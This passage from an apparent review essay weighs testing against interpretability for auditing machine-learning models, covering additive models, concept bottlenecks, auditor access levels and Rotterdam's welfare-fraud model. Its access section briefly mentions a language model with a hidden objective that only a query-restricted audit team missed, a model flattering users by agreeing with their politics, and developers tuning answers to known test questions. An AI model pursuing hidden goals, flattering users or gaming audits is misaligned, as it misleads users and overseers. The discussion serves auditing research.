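This is encouraging but limited evidence. The researchers knew the two main rules beforehand and could check their sign against hundreds of models, whereas an auditor usually has one model and no list of rules to look for. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) supports using a model's internals to anticipate its behavior on unfamiliar data, but concedes that detecting failures on such data remains a significant challenge. *Position* (2026), which calls for a science of AI based on how models develop during training, sensibly proposes that an explanation should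 predict when a model will work on new data, when it will fail and which changes would alter the outcome. People who check an explanation only on the kind of data that produced it may wrongly believe they understand the model.

### What developers, regulators and affected people need

Predicting failures matters most to developers, who also want to fix them. A developer who knows that the kidney model relies on the timing of blood tests can expect trouble at a hospital that draws blood at a different hour, and she can try to reduce that reliance. In a preliminary experiment, D'Amour and colleagues removed the time stamps before training, and the model did just as well on the ordinary test. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) checks prostate cancer models for another warning sign, a predicted risk that changes direction as one measurement rises when doctors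 would expect it to only rise or only fall.

A regulator approving a model will mostly want test results, but the cues it relies on can suggest which further tests to demand and where to forbid the model's use. After an accident, the regulator must explain a single event, and average accuracy is of little help. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a partly self-driving car that does not slow down for a cyclist. The investigator needs a detailed record of how the car reached its decision, while the driver only needs to know, in time, that the car has not recognized the cyclist.

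Regulators also have to check whether a model bases its decisions on unlawful grounds, which is a reason to inspect it even if inspection doesn't help predict failures. A lender's model might predict defaults very accurately by using applicants' ethnic origin, and regulators couldn't tell from its accuracy whether it did.

*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) points out that a person contesting a decision might have received a different one from another model that was just as good. It cites a rule of thumb that two independently trained models disagree on about as many cases as either gets wrong. The rule is rough, since D'Amour and colleagues' 50 photograph models were each wrong about 24% of the time, while pairs of them disagreed on 16% of the pictures. Still, a patient or applicant who loses out because of such a disagreement has reason to complain, whatever the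 model's overall accuracy. Someone has to train other copies of the model and compare them to find these disagreements, because a list of the cues that this model used would not reveal them.

An explanation for a patient can be much shorter than a full account of the system. *The regulation of artificial intelligence for health in Brazil* suggests that it should cover one of three things: the main factors, preferably in order of importance; the factors that decisively affected the result; or the reasons for divergent results. In *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, Ploug and Holm (2025) argue that current concepts of explainability cannot accommodate patients' interests, so an explanation that satisfies an engineer may be of little use to a patient.

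### The case for relying on tests

The philosopher Alex John London argues that medicine has never required the understanding that critics demand of AI. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain. They have used lithium to stabilize mood for half a century, though its mechanism is still uncertain. Patients benefited anyway, and careful trials are a better reason to trust a treatment than a theory of why it should work.

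Mistaken theories have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return, until trials showed the theory was false. In London's view, a plausible account of how a model works could mislead doctors in the same way. Doctors' own judgments are often opaque too, and a computer model's accuracy is easier to measure and improve. If a hospital chooses a less accurate model because people can understand it, some patients will go undiagnosed.

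London wants developers to test each system on several data sets, find the conditions in which it becomes inaccurate, and compare it with ordinary care in trials that measure patient outcomes. He thinks hospitals should then use it only for the task it was tested on, and keep checking it.

Marzyeh Ghassemi and two colleagues made a different objection in 2021. They doubt that current explanations can justify individual decisions, so they favor thorough validation. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) summarize the problem in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* before replying to it. A heatmap may highlight a kidney in a scan, but the doctor can't tell whether the model responded to the kidney or to something else in the same place, so she has to judge by intuition whether the explanation makes sense. Ghassemi and her colleagues accept that explanations can be useful for studying a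 model's behavior in general.

Explanations may even mislead people. According to Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*, Babic and colleagues say after-the-fact explanations produce "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how the model works. *To explain or not to explain?* cites experimental evidence that explanations can make it harder for people to recognize wrong predictions.

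### How far the objections reach

London can accept that tied models may rely on different cues and that conditions of use vary, because his proposal is a way of dealing with both. The comparison with medicines is weakest when models change. A trial of aspirin tests a substance that manufacturers can reproduce, whereas retraining a network with a new seed can produce a model with different weaknesses. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a stress test result applies to one trained model and not to its design, so a trial of last year's version may provide little evidence about this year's.

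The comparison with drugs is stronger for a model that stays fixed. Drug trials can't list every difference between patients either, and doctors routinely treat people unlike those in the trials. Cinà and colleagues reply that hospitals do require some understanding of complex tools. For instance, only specialists may operate X-ray machines, because someone has to control how the machines can fail. This is a fair point about training staff, but a radiographer's general knowledge of the machine doesn't explain each image. The example therefore supports inspecting the system more than explaining its output for every patient.

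Cinà and colleagues also note that trials are slow, expensive and often unrepresentative of ordinary practice. These are good reasons to screen models before a trial and discard any that rely on something medically implausible. These problems with trials don't make explanations better evidence, and Cinà and colleagues don't claim they do.

Ghassemi objects to the assumption that people can identify the cues correctly. Cinà and colleagues answer that this objection applies mainly to images. In a patient's record, an explanation can name an input such as blood glucose, and a doctor knows what that means. But the explanation may still be wrong about how much the input mattered. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, published in April 2026, still finds that after-the-fact explanations are unstable and only partly reflect what the model does. For heatmaps that accompany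 individual diagnoses, then, Ghassemi and her colleagues have the stronger argument. Their objection is weaker against an audit like that of the airplane classifier, where researchers treated a heatmap as a clue and then edited pictures to test it.

### What would make inspection unnecessary

Measuring reliance requires only inputs and outputs, so a defender of testing can claim it as a test of results. D'Amour and colleagues themselves recommend stress tests, some of which alter one feature of an input and compare the outputs. Much of the dispute is therefore about how people choose what to test. To make inspection unnecessary for predicting failures, a program of tests would have to include:

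- data from every setting in which people will use the model, with enough cases from each group. In D'Amour and colleagues' test of skin models, one skin type had only 109 pictures, too few to say much about how accuracy varied;
- edits to every cue that might matter, including combinations. Testing 20 cues one at a time takes 20 edits, but there are more than a million ways to combine them;
- a repeat of the tests whenever someone retrains the model or changes how its inputs are prepared;
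- monitoring in use, with correct answers that arrive soon enough to prevent serious harm. A bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

A camera that sorts bottles in one factory might meet these conditions, because the lighting stays the same, staff can check bottles every hour, and mistakes do little harm. A hospital system used in many places rarely could. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) tries to reduce the amount of testing by defining the smallest stress test that can decide between two candidate models. This helps when the candidates are already known, but an auditor who doesn't suspect the padding has no rival model to compare.

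Whether testing is enough also depends on how much humans supervise the model. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review of arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case for rejecting black boxes that act on their own, but not for rejecting all medical AI that lacks explanations.

### What explanations cost

Beaudouin and colleagues argue that an explanation is worth providing only if its total benefits to society exceed its costs, which include creating and storing records of a system's decisions. Cinà and colleagues note that an explanation can also compromise privacy by helping an outsider work out whether a particular person's data were used in training.

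London worries that explanations will reduce accuracy, but how much they do depends on what kind of explanation people want. Auditing an existing model takes time and money but leaves its accuracy unchanged. Replacing it with a readable model might lower accuracy, although Rudin disputes that this is generally necessary. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found no significant difference between studies with and without explanations, which averaged 0.916 and 0.891 on a measure of how well a model outlines a tumor, where 1 is perfect. But only 18.8% of the studies included any explanation, and most of those added heatmaps to a finished model, which could not have changed its accuracy. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about readable models.

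A calculation shows when a loss of accuracy might be acceptable. Suppose a clinic will screen 1,000 people who have a disease. A black box normally finds 900 of them and a readable model finds 880, so choosing the readable model means missing 20 more. Now suppose the black box may have a shortcut that testing failed to reveal, which would make it find only 600 at this clinic. If p is the probability of such a shortcut, the black box misses 100 + 300p people on average, and the readable model misses 120. The readable model misses fewer people on average when p is greater than 1 in 15, or about 7%.

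This assumption favors the readable model, because it supposes that people reading the model would always notice the shortcut and could remove it without losing any more accuracy. Thorough testing lowers p and strengthens London's case. A clinic with new cameras and few test images has less reason to believe that p is small.

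## Building a model that people can read directly

A developer who worries about shortcuts can train an opaque model and inspect it afterward, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the airplane classifier, or restrict the training so that people can read the finished model. *Data Science Principles for Interpretable and Explainable AI* (Sankaran, 2024) defines an interpretable model as one whose design makes it easy to describe accurately and to alter. With a short rule list, for example, a person can work out the model's answer by hand and delete a rule that looks wrong. A weighted sum with hundreds of terms is much harder to follow, even though its form is just as simple.

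### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, such as bail or medical treatment, developers should train readable models instead of trying to explain opaque ones. She uses "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that imitates the opaque one. If the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the opaque model. An explanation that agrees with the opaque model in 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%, and a person who relies on it may not know which group a given case falls in.

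Even an explanation that agrees with a model in nearly every case can identify the wrong cue. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a secret tool that American courts use to estimate the likelihood of reoffending. The news organization ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS's scores that depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so the simple model could have used race as a stand-in for them, and COMPAS may not use race at all.

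COMPAS also requires more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If clerks mistype 1% of them at random, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error. Rudin compares it with a model that an algorithm called CORELS learned from data:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
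- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS searches for the list of rules that minimizes

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules.

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule is included only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. On records from Broward County, Florida, the three rules and COMPAS had similar rates of correct predictions and false alarms. The first rule is open to objection because it treats young men and young women differently, but a defendant can see this and contest it. A judge can also see that the rules don't use the seriousness of the current charge. COMPAS doesn't use it either, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

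Rudin suggests a law that would forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate readable model exists. Her weaker alternative would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate readable methods are at the same task. She concedes that readable models can take more expertise and computing time to build, and that companies would struggle to charge for each use of a three-rule model.

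### Adding up curves

Rules like these are coarse. Someone with two prior offenses changes from "arrest" to "no arrest" on his 24th birthday. A generalized additive model (GAM) can change its prediction more gradually. It converts each input into a number of points and adds them up:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

Here p is the predicted probability, and the left side is the log odds. Each x is an input, such as age, and each f is a curve that gives the points for every value of that input. The baseline, β₀, is the same for everyone. Logistic regression, an older and very common method, is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

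The explainable boosting machine (EBM), which Nori and colleagues include in their software, is a modern way to learn the curves. In simplified form, it works as follows:

1. Start with every curve flat at zero.
2. Take one input, such as age, and look for errors in the current predictions. Suppose the model gives every patient a 10% risk of dying, but 14% of those over 70 died. A small decision tree that sees only age can find this gap of four percentage points.
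3. Raise the age curve above 70 by a small fraction of the gap, such as a hundredth.
4. Do the same for the next input, using the errors that remain, and cycle through all the inputs thousands of times.
5. Repeat the whole process on many random samples of the training data and average the resulting curves. The variation between samples gives a rough idea of how uncertain each curve is.

The small steps matter when two inputs carry similar information. With large steps, whichever input came first would get most of the credit.

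Some effects depend on two inputs together. *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* (Lou, Caruana and colleagues, 2013) therefore adds a few terms that each combine a pair of inputs. The algorithm learns the single curves first, ranks the pairs by how much of the remaining error they could explain, and keeps the best ones. People can still view each pair as a colored grid.

### One patient's score

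*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) applied this method to the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, about 11% of whom had died. The model has 56 terms, one for each of its 46 inputs and one for each of the 10 pairs of inputs it uses, out of 1,035 possible pairs.

The example patient is 86 years old and has asthma and very low diastolic blood pressure. The first three values in the table come from the paper, but the asthma value is only an illustration. The example treats all other terms as zero.

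| Term | Points | Total so far | Probability of dying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.20 | −2.20 | 10% |
| Age 86 | +0.35 | −1.85 | 14% |
| Low diastolic pressure | +1.00 | −0.85 | 30% |
| Asthma | −0.30 | −1.15 | 24% |

The last column converts each total into a probability with the formula 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−total)).

Each input's curve shows how much this model relies on that input, without any need for estimation. The age curve is at 0 for a patient of 70 and at 0.35 for a patient of 86, so this change in age adds 0.35 points for every patient, apart from the effect of any pair terms that include age. A heatmap of a neural network does not guarantee how the output will change when an input changes.

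### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

A project in the mid-1990s aimed to predict which pneumonia patients needed a hospital bed and which could safely stay at home. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. But a less accurate program, trained on data from the same project, learned a readable rule that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die.

Caruana recounts in an AAAS abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, that the researchers asked the project's doctors about this pattern. The doctors thought it was probably real, even though they considered asthma a serious danger. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to admit might have sent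 asthmatic patients home without the care that had lowered their death rate.

The neural networks had presumably learned the same pattern. The researchers knew how to correct it, for example by retraining without asthmatic patients, but they could not tell what other similar patterns the networks had learned. They chose logistic regression instead of the neural networks for the planned trial.

Caruana and colleagues' additive model also gave asthma a negative score. Doctors can set that term to zero, which raises the example patient's risk from 24% to 30%. They can also change it so that asthma adds risk, and a value of +0.30 would raise the patient's risk to 37%. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so removing one doesn't raise or lower the predictions overall.

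The other curves showed more problems. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, perhaps for the same reason, and the original team had not noticed either effect. The curve for heart rate had an odd shape because 91% of patients had a recorded rate of zero. Apparently, whoever prepared the data had entered every normal rate as zero.

Correcting the asthma pattern would probably have lowered the model's score on an ordinary test, because the test patients with asthma received the same intensive care as those in the training data. Whether the pattern is a fault depends on the model's purpose. In slides from a talk, Caruana (2022) calls the original model good for health insurers, who need to predict deaths under existing care, but says it needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments.

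The curves show how the model calculates risk, not what causes death. If developers added an input and retrained the model, some of the other curves would change. Large models are also harder to read. Caruana and colleagues also built a model to predict which patients would return to the hospital within 30 days, and it had 4,456 terms. It gave one patient a probability of about 93%. Her six largest terms, all for drugs she had received, added 1.54 points. That was about a third of the net rise above the baseline, so someone who read only those six terms would miss most of the calculation.

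### What readable models cost in accuracy

In early comparisons, additive models were about as accurate as opaque ones. Caruana and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Guessing scores 0.5. Their additive model scored 0.858 on pneumonia, compared with 0.846 for a random forest, which averages many decision trees. On readmissions it scored 0.783, and the best opaque model scored 0.784. Nori and colleagues, who developed the EBM, found it about as accurate as opaque methods on five datasets.

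A much larger comparison is less favorable. TabArena is a public leaderboard for tabular data, which is data in rows and columns, such as patient records. *TabAbax* (2026) reproduces the leaderboard's October 2026 results for 99 methods on 51 datasets. The versions in this table are tuned and combine several models, except for Kumo-Tabular, which ran with its default settings.

| Method | Readable? | Elo rating | How much lower the best method's error was, on average |
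|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | No | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | No | 1,411 | 17.1% |
| EBM | Yes | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| Random forest | No | 1,173 | 22.7% |
| Linear model | Yes | 988 | 33.8% |

Elo ratings, which come from chess, predict how often one method will beat another. A lead of 400 points means about ten expected wins for every loss (*TabPFN-3*, 2026). LightGBM should therefore beat the EBM on about 71% of datasets, and Kumo-Tabular on about 98%. The EBM should beat the random forest on about 61%. A single EBM with default settings is easier to read than a combination, but its rating is only 1,192.

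Elo counts wins and gives every dataset equal influence, as *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) notes, so it doesn't show how large the differences are. The last column does, and there the EBM is fairly close to LightGBM. Both are now far behind the leaders, most of which are large networks pretrained on many tables. LightGBM ranked third in the launch results of *TabArena* (2025) but had dropped to 25th by October 2026. Rudin's claim that methods differ little on well-prepared tables was easier to defend when boosted trees were the main competition.

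The accuracy lost by using a readable model also varies from one dataset to another. *XNNTab* (2025) compares methods on seven datasets using macro F1, an accuracy measure that gives every category equal weight. On one dataset, logistic regression scored 0.701 and XGBoost, another kind of boosted trees, scored 0.716. On another, logistic regression scored 0.358 and XGBoost 0.974, but a single decision tree scored 0.932. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends mainly on combinations of many inputs but stay competitive on small tables.

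A developer who wants a readable model should try several kinds. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 kinds on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines (EBMs) and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, generally did best at predicting quantities. Methods that explicitly look for very small models took much longer to train.

Rudin objects to comparing models on fixed datasets because this doesn't measure how much developers can improve the data using what they read in a model. When she helped to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but interpreting the results and reprocessing the data led to significant improvements. This is one project, described by someone who worked on it, but the heart rates recorded as zero are the kind of problem she means.

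### Why one dataset allows many good models

Rudin also gives a reason to expect that accurate readable models exist, which is that many different models often have nearly the same accuracy. The Rashomon set is her name for the models whose accuracy falls within a chosen margin of the best one. A limited number of cases can rule out bad models but often can't single out one good model, as D'Amour and colleagues' 1,000 models of eye pressure showed. For example, if a table contains ten pairs of inputs that nearly always agree, such as age and years since leaving school, a model can use either input from each pair, which gives 1,024 combinations with almost the same score.

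Rudin argues that if the set of accurate models for a dataset is large and varied, it probably contains some simple ones. She points out that very different algorithms often do about equally well on the same data. In 2018, the company FICO ran a credit-scoring competition and told entrants to build a black box and then explain it. One team submitted an additive model instead and won a prize. Rudin reports that readable models were as accurate as black boxes on that data.

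The argument suggests that a readable model is likely to exist, but one isn't guaranteed and may be hard to find. The Rashomon set also depends on the best available score. When a new opaque method raises that score, the set shrinks and some readable models may drop out of it. The TabArena results suggest this has happened for many tables. A seller could then escape Rudin's stricter law by showing that a black box is slightly more accurate. A large set can also include models that use shortcuts, so developers still have to check which cues their readable model relies on.

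### Images and the concept bottleneck

Additive models are of little use for photographs, because the same pixel may show sky in one picture and a wing in the next. They have a similar problem with text, since a word's meaning depends on the words around it. *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) says that complex models can be more accurate when the true relationship is complex and the data are varied and plentiful. Images and text often meet both conditions, and Rudin accepts that neural networks have greatly improved computer vision. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which also argues for readable models, counts sorting images on the internet as a low-stakes use. An opaque model may be a reasonable choice there, but other image tasks, such as reading medical scans, have higher stakes.

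For images, Rudin proposes a network that compares parts of a picture with prototypes, which are parts of training pictures. To identify a clay-colored sparrow, it compares the bird's head, throat and feathers with examples from known sparrows and adds up the similarities. She reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ones they are based on. If an airplane classifier used a patch of sky as a prototype, a developer could see that prototype. But the network also learns how to measure similarity, so a person can see that it matched two patches without knowing what made them match.

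A concept bottleneck model works in two stages. The first stage estimates whether a picture shows each of several concepts that people have chosen, such as "wings", "tail" and "engines", and the second uses only those estimates to decide whether the picture shows an airplane. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, who introduced the name in 2020, tested the design on knee X-rays, among other images. If the model misses a bone spur, a doctor can correct that estimate and see how the predicted severity changes.

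The estimates can carry information beyond the concepts they are named for, a weakness researchers call leakage. Suppose the first stage gives "wings" a value of 0.98 when an airplane is in front of sky and 0.91 when it is in a hangar. Both values mean "yes", so someone checking the concepts would find nothing wrong. But the second stage can treat values above 0.95 differently, and so use information about the background. Training both stages together encourages leakage because the extra information improves the final answer.

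Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues demonstrated leakage in 2021 with handwritten digits. The only concepts were whether a digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5, and the task was to tell odd digits from even ones. On pictures of other digits, the correct value of both concepts is always "no", which gives no information about whether the digit is odd or even. The model still did much better than chance.

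Rounding each estimate to 0 or 1 would stop the leak in the airplane example, though it might reduce accuracy. Rounding wouldn't help if the first stage had learned to infer wings from the sky. An auditor can test for that by changing only the sky and checking whether the value for "wings" changes.

### Language models designed to be readable

Developers are trying to make language models readable by design, as an alternative to inspecting ordinary ones after training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), researchers at OpenAI forced most of a model's weights to be zero, so that each unit has only a few connections. For each of several simple tasks, they then removed as much of the network as they could without losing the ability to do the task, leaving what is called a circuit. One task was to close quoted text in computer code with the same kind of quotation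 mark that opened it.

The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text about equally well. When the researchers disabled only the circuit, performance on the task fell severely, confirming that the model depended on it. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that people could explain many of the remaining weights individually, far more than in ordinary models.

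OpenAI's researchers estimated that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. They also had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, far fewer than leading language models have. They suggest training a sparse model alongside an existing one, with connections that translate between the two, but have only preliminary results.

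Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, uses something closer to a concept bottleneck. Its *Steerling-8B* (2026) presents a language model that the company says can trace each piece of text it produces to its input, to concepts people understand and to its training data. The company's *Steering Interpretable Language Models* says that every prediction must pass through these concepts, so users can strengthen or suppress a concept without retraining the model.

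Guide Labs trained the model on 1.35 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words, and says its performance is "within range" of models trained on two to seven times as much data. That suggests that making the model interpretable reduces its performance only modestly, though "within range" does not mean equal. The company also claims in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) that its models become more capable and more interpretable as they grow. Guide Labs produced all these results itself, so they need independent confirmation.

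In an online forum discussion of *Steerling-8B*, one commenter objected that training a model to match labeled concepts could make it look readable even if those concepts had no effect on its decisions. The model also learned thousands of unlabeled concepts. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes some that researchers could name afterward, including British spelling and typing errors. Information can also reach the output through unlabeled concepts, so an auditor would have to suppress individual concepts and check whether the text changes as expected from their labels.

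### Do people notice a visible model's mistakes?

Making a model readable helps only if its readers notice what is wrong with it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), a series of experiments with 3,800 participants. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with help from a model that added up weighted inputs. Some saw the weights, while others saw only the inputs and the predicted price. The model used either two inputs or eight, but both versions made the same predictions.

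Participants who saw the weights of the two-input model were better at working out what it would predict, but the researchers did not find that these participants followed its advice more closely when doing so would have helped. When the model made large mistakes about unusual apartments, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms, people who could see the weights were worse at correcting them. The researchers think the extra information overloaded people and distracted them from the unusual apartment.

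These participants weren't property experts and judged one apartment at a time, whereas the pneumonia researchers could study whole curves before anyone used the model and had doctors to ask. The experiments are therefore weak evidence against expert review before a model goes into use. They are stronger evidence against relying on doctors to catch errors when a hospital displays each patient's points beside the predicted risk.

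## What access an auditor needs and what the law grants

Developers can examine their own models whenever they like, but outside auditors see only what a developer agrees to show them or what the law requires it to show. That may be as little as the model's answers to the auditors' questions.

### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels of auditor access. With black-box access, an auditor can send the system chosen inputs and study the outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also examine the weights and internal activity, train the model further, and calculate gradients, which show how the output would change if any number inside the model changed slightly. Outside-the-box access covers material about how the developers built and use the system, such as training data, source code,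 documentation and the results of internal tests.

Developers can also grant an intermediate level of access, which Casper and colleagues call grey-box access. For example, they might reveal the probability behind each answer. An auditor who sees only "airplane" or "other" will miss any change in probability too small to flip the answer.

| Access | What it can establish about reliance | What remains unknown |
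|---|---|---|
| Queries, answers only | Whether changing a suspected cue changes the answer | Smaller effects, and any cue that nobody suspected |
| Queries with scores | How much the score changes | Any cue that nobody suspected |
| White-box | Which parts of an input contributed to the score, and whether the model's internal activity carries information about a cue | Where the model learned to use the cue |
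| Training data and documentation | Which cues went with the right answer in training, and how developers prepare the inputs | Whether the model uses those cues |

An auditor can measure a model's reliance on a cue with queries alone, but must first know which cue to test. Heatmaps led researchers to suspect that the airplane classifier relied on the padding, and calculating those heatmaps required the network's weights.

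An auditor who can only query a system also can't examine its parts separately. If a chatbot refuses a request, the auditor can't tell whether the model or a separate filter caused the refusal. A developer who knows the test questions in advance can adjust the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem.

Casper and colleagues also argue that a limited number of queries can reveal a fault but never rule one out. Their example is a language model that may flatter users by agreeing with their politics. With queries alone, an auditor's only evidence against this is conversations in which it didn't happen. With white-box access, she can train a small classifier to predict a user's politics from the model's internal activity. If the classifier fails, that is stronger evidence that the model won't treat conservatives and liberals differently, though a better classifier might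 succeed. Even if a classifier succeeds, the model may not use the information, just as some of Li and colleagues' attention heads predicted a rule without causing it.

Casper and colleagues' evidence on white-box methods is strongest for attacks, or inputs designed to make a system fail. Gradients make these inputs far more efficient to find. Their case for white-box explanations rests more on the weaknesses of black-box methods, which often misidentify the causes of an output, than on proof that white-box explanations are right. Still, in an experiment with several audit teams, only the team restricted to queries missed a language model's hidden objective.

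Because findings can differ so much between these levels of access, Casper and colleagues want auditors to state which level they had. "We found no reliance on ethnic origin" means little if the auditors could only send a hundred applications and read the replies.

### Trade secrets, security and cost

Companies object to giving auditors access because auditors could leak their models. A competitor could copy a leaked model, and criminals could remove its safeguards. In 2021, while lobbying the European Union about its planned AI law, Google also claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance, such as testing inputs and outputs, than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. The claim is partly right for an auditor checking which information a model relies on, because a neural network's source code mostly describes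 how to train and run it, and what the network learned is in the weights.

Developers can reduce the risk of leaks by giving auditors a limited interface. The model stays on the developer's servers, and auditors send it tests that can use the weights but not copy them. Developers can also give auditors a mock model and mock data to practice on, then run the finished tests on the real model and data.

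Such an interface is hard to design because the values it reports can reveal the weights it hides. Suppose it reports the number entering a connection, 2, and the product of that number and the hidden weight, 6. The auditor can work out that the weight is 3, and could reconstruct the model by repeating this. But seeing a small fraction of the weights directly would probably do no harm. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a procedure for ruling on requests that a developer considers too revealing.

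Auditors could also work on secure premises, where they can examine everything without taking anything away. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities. Confidentiality duties can support either arrangement. Financial auditors sign nondisclosure agreements, and US law also restricts their conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues think such rules could reduce the risk of leaks to roughly that posed by a company's own employees, whom competitors regularly try to hire. They concede that without a legal framework, developers may find it harder to enforce these duties on auditors than on their own staff.

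These measures protect a model's weights better than they protect the company's ideas. An auditor who learns how the company trains its models will still know this after the audit, even if she copied no files.

Cost is a weaker objection to auditing small models than large ones. On-site audits require travel, secure rooms and the time of people who know the system. But if a developer provides working code, auditors don't have to rebuild it. Casper and colleagues note that developers may spend weeks or months finding the right settings for further training, work that an auditor would otherwise have to repeat.

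### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model, built with help from the consulting firm Accenture, to decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. The model scored each person between 0 and 1 using 315 inputs, including age, gender, languages, neighborhood and caseworkers' comments on physical appearance. The city investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers in an average year. Some received home visits, and small errors could cost people their benefits.

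The model consisted of 500 decision trees, each of which applied up to nine tests to a person's data. Anyone could follow a single tree, but not the combined effect of all 500.

Journalists at Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, spent nearly two years asking governments across Europe for models of this kind. Of the dozens of cities they contacted, only Rotterdam gave them the model. The city first released the training code, a list of the inputs with their importance, performance evaluations and a handbook for data scientists. After long negotiations, it also released the trained model and descriptions of the inputs.

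Rotterdam refused to release the training data for privacy reasons and sent charts of each input instead. The journalists discovered that the file behind the charts contained the real records, without names, phone numbers or postcodes. The city confirmed it had disclosed them by mistake. After consulting lawyers and privacy experts, the journalists decided to store the records securely for their analysis and delete them after publication. They never received the labels showing which people investigators had found to have broken the rules.

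To test gender, the journalists made two copies of the records, one with everyone set to male and the other with everyone set to female. They left the other 314 inputs alone and ran both copies through the model. The average difference between the two sets of scores is the model's reliance on gender. They did the same for every other input, and also compared the real groups using the unchanged records. They counted a person as high-risk if the score was in the top tenth for the original records.

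| Cue | Comparing the real groups | Changing only this cue |
|---|---|---|
| Being a parent | Parents over-represented among high scorers by a factor of almost 1.7 | Over-represented by a factor of 1.09 with one child |
| Gender | Women's average score 0.01 higher | Women's average score almost 0.02 higher |
| Dutch language requirement | Almost twice as likely to be high-risk without a pass | More than 1.5 times as likely |

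Most of the difference for parents came from other inputs that tend to go with having children, such as having been in a relationship. For women, however, other inputs partly offset the effect of gender, so anyone who compared only the scores of real men and women would have underestimated the model's reliance on gender.

When the journalists changed only gender, the 0.02 difference in score made women 1.25 times as likely as men to be rated high-risk, because a small increase can push people just below the threshold over it. Age had a larger effect. Changing it alone could move the average score from 0.45 to 0.559, with younger people scoring higher.

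About 20 of the inputs concerned language, which the journalists considered the closest stand-in for ethnic origin. When they changed all the inputs about proficiency in Dutch together, people with poor Dutch were 2.22 times as likely to be rated high-risk as people with good Dutch. Testing each input separately would have understated the difference. An auditor needs a description of the inputs to know which ones belong together, but Rotterdam couldn't explain what a language code of 0 meant, although many recipients had it.

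The journalists could not test every combination of 315 inputs, so they built a few profiles from their results and interviews with recipients. When they gave everyone in the records the characteristics of a migrant mother, people were more than five times as likely to be rated high-risk as when they gave everyone those of a single Dutch man.

Because the labels were missing, the journalists could show that the model gave women higher scores, but not whether it wrongly flagged women more often than men. The records also underrepresented young people, which mattered because age was by far the most important input. They included only 52 people under 27, when a typical sample of that size would have had about 880. Changing one input at a time also created some implausible people, such as someone over 60 with a young child. The journalists repeated their tests on artificial records designed to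 resemble the real ones and mostly found similar results.

They had the complete model, but their tests of reliance used it only to turn inputs into scores. An interface with unlimited queries would have been enough for these tests if the city had also supplied a list of inputs and some realistic records to edit. The code also contained a script, which queries could not have revealed, to check whether the model flagged certain groups too often. Rotterdam admitted that it had not used the script.

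Accounts differ on why Rotterdam stopped using the model in 2021. The city told Lighthouse Reports that its own assessments had found bias it couldn't remove. A story carried by the Rainforest Journalism Fund instead attributes the decision to government-backed outside auditors, who found that some of the data could bias the results and that citizens couldn't tell whether the model had flagged them. Both may have contributed.

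### What inspectors may see under the EU AI Act

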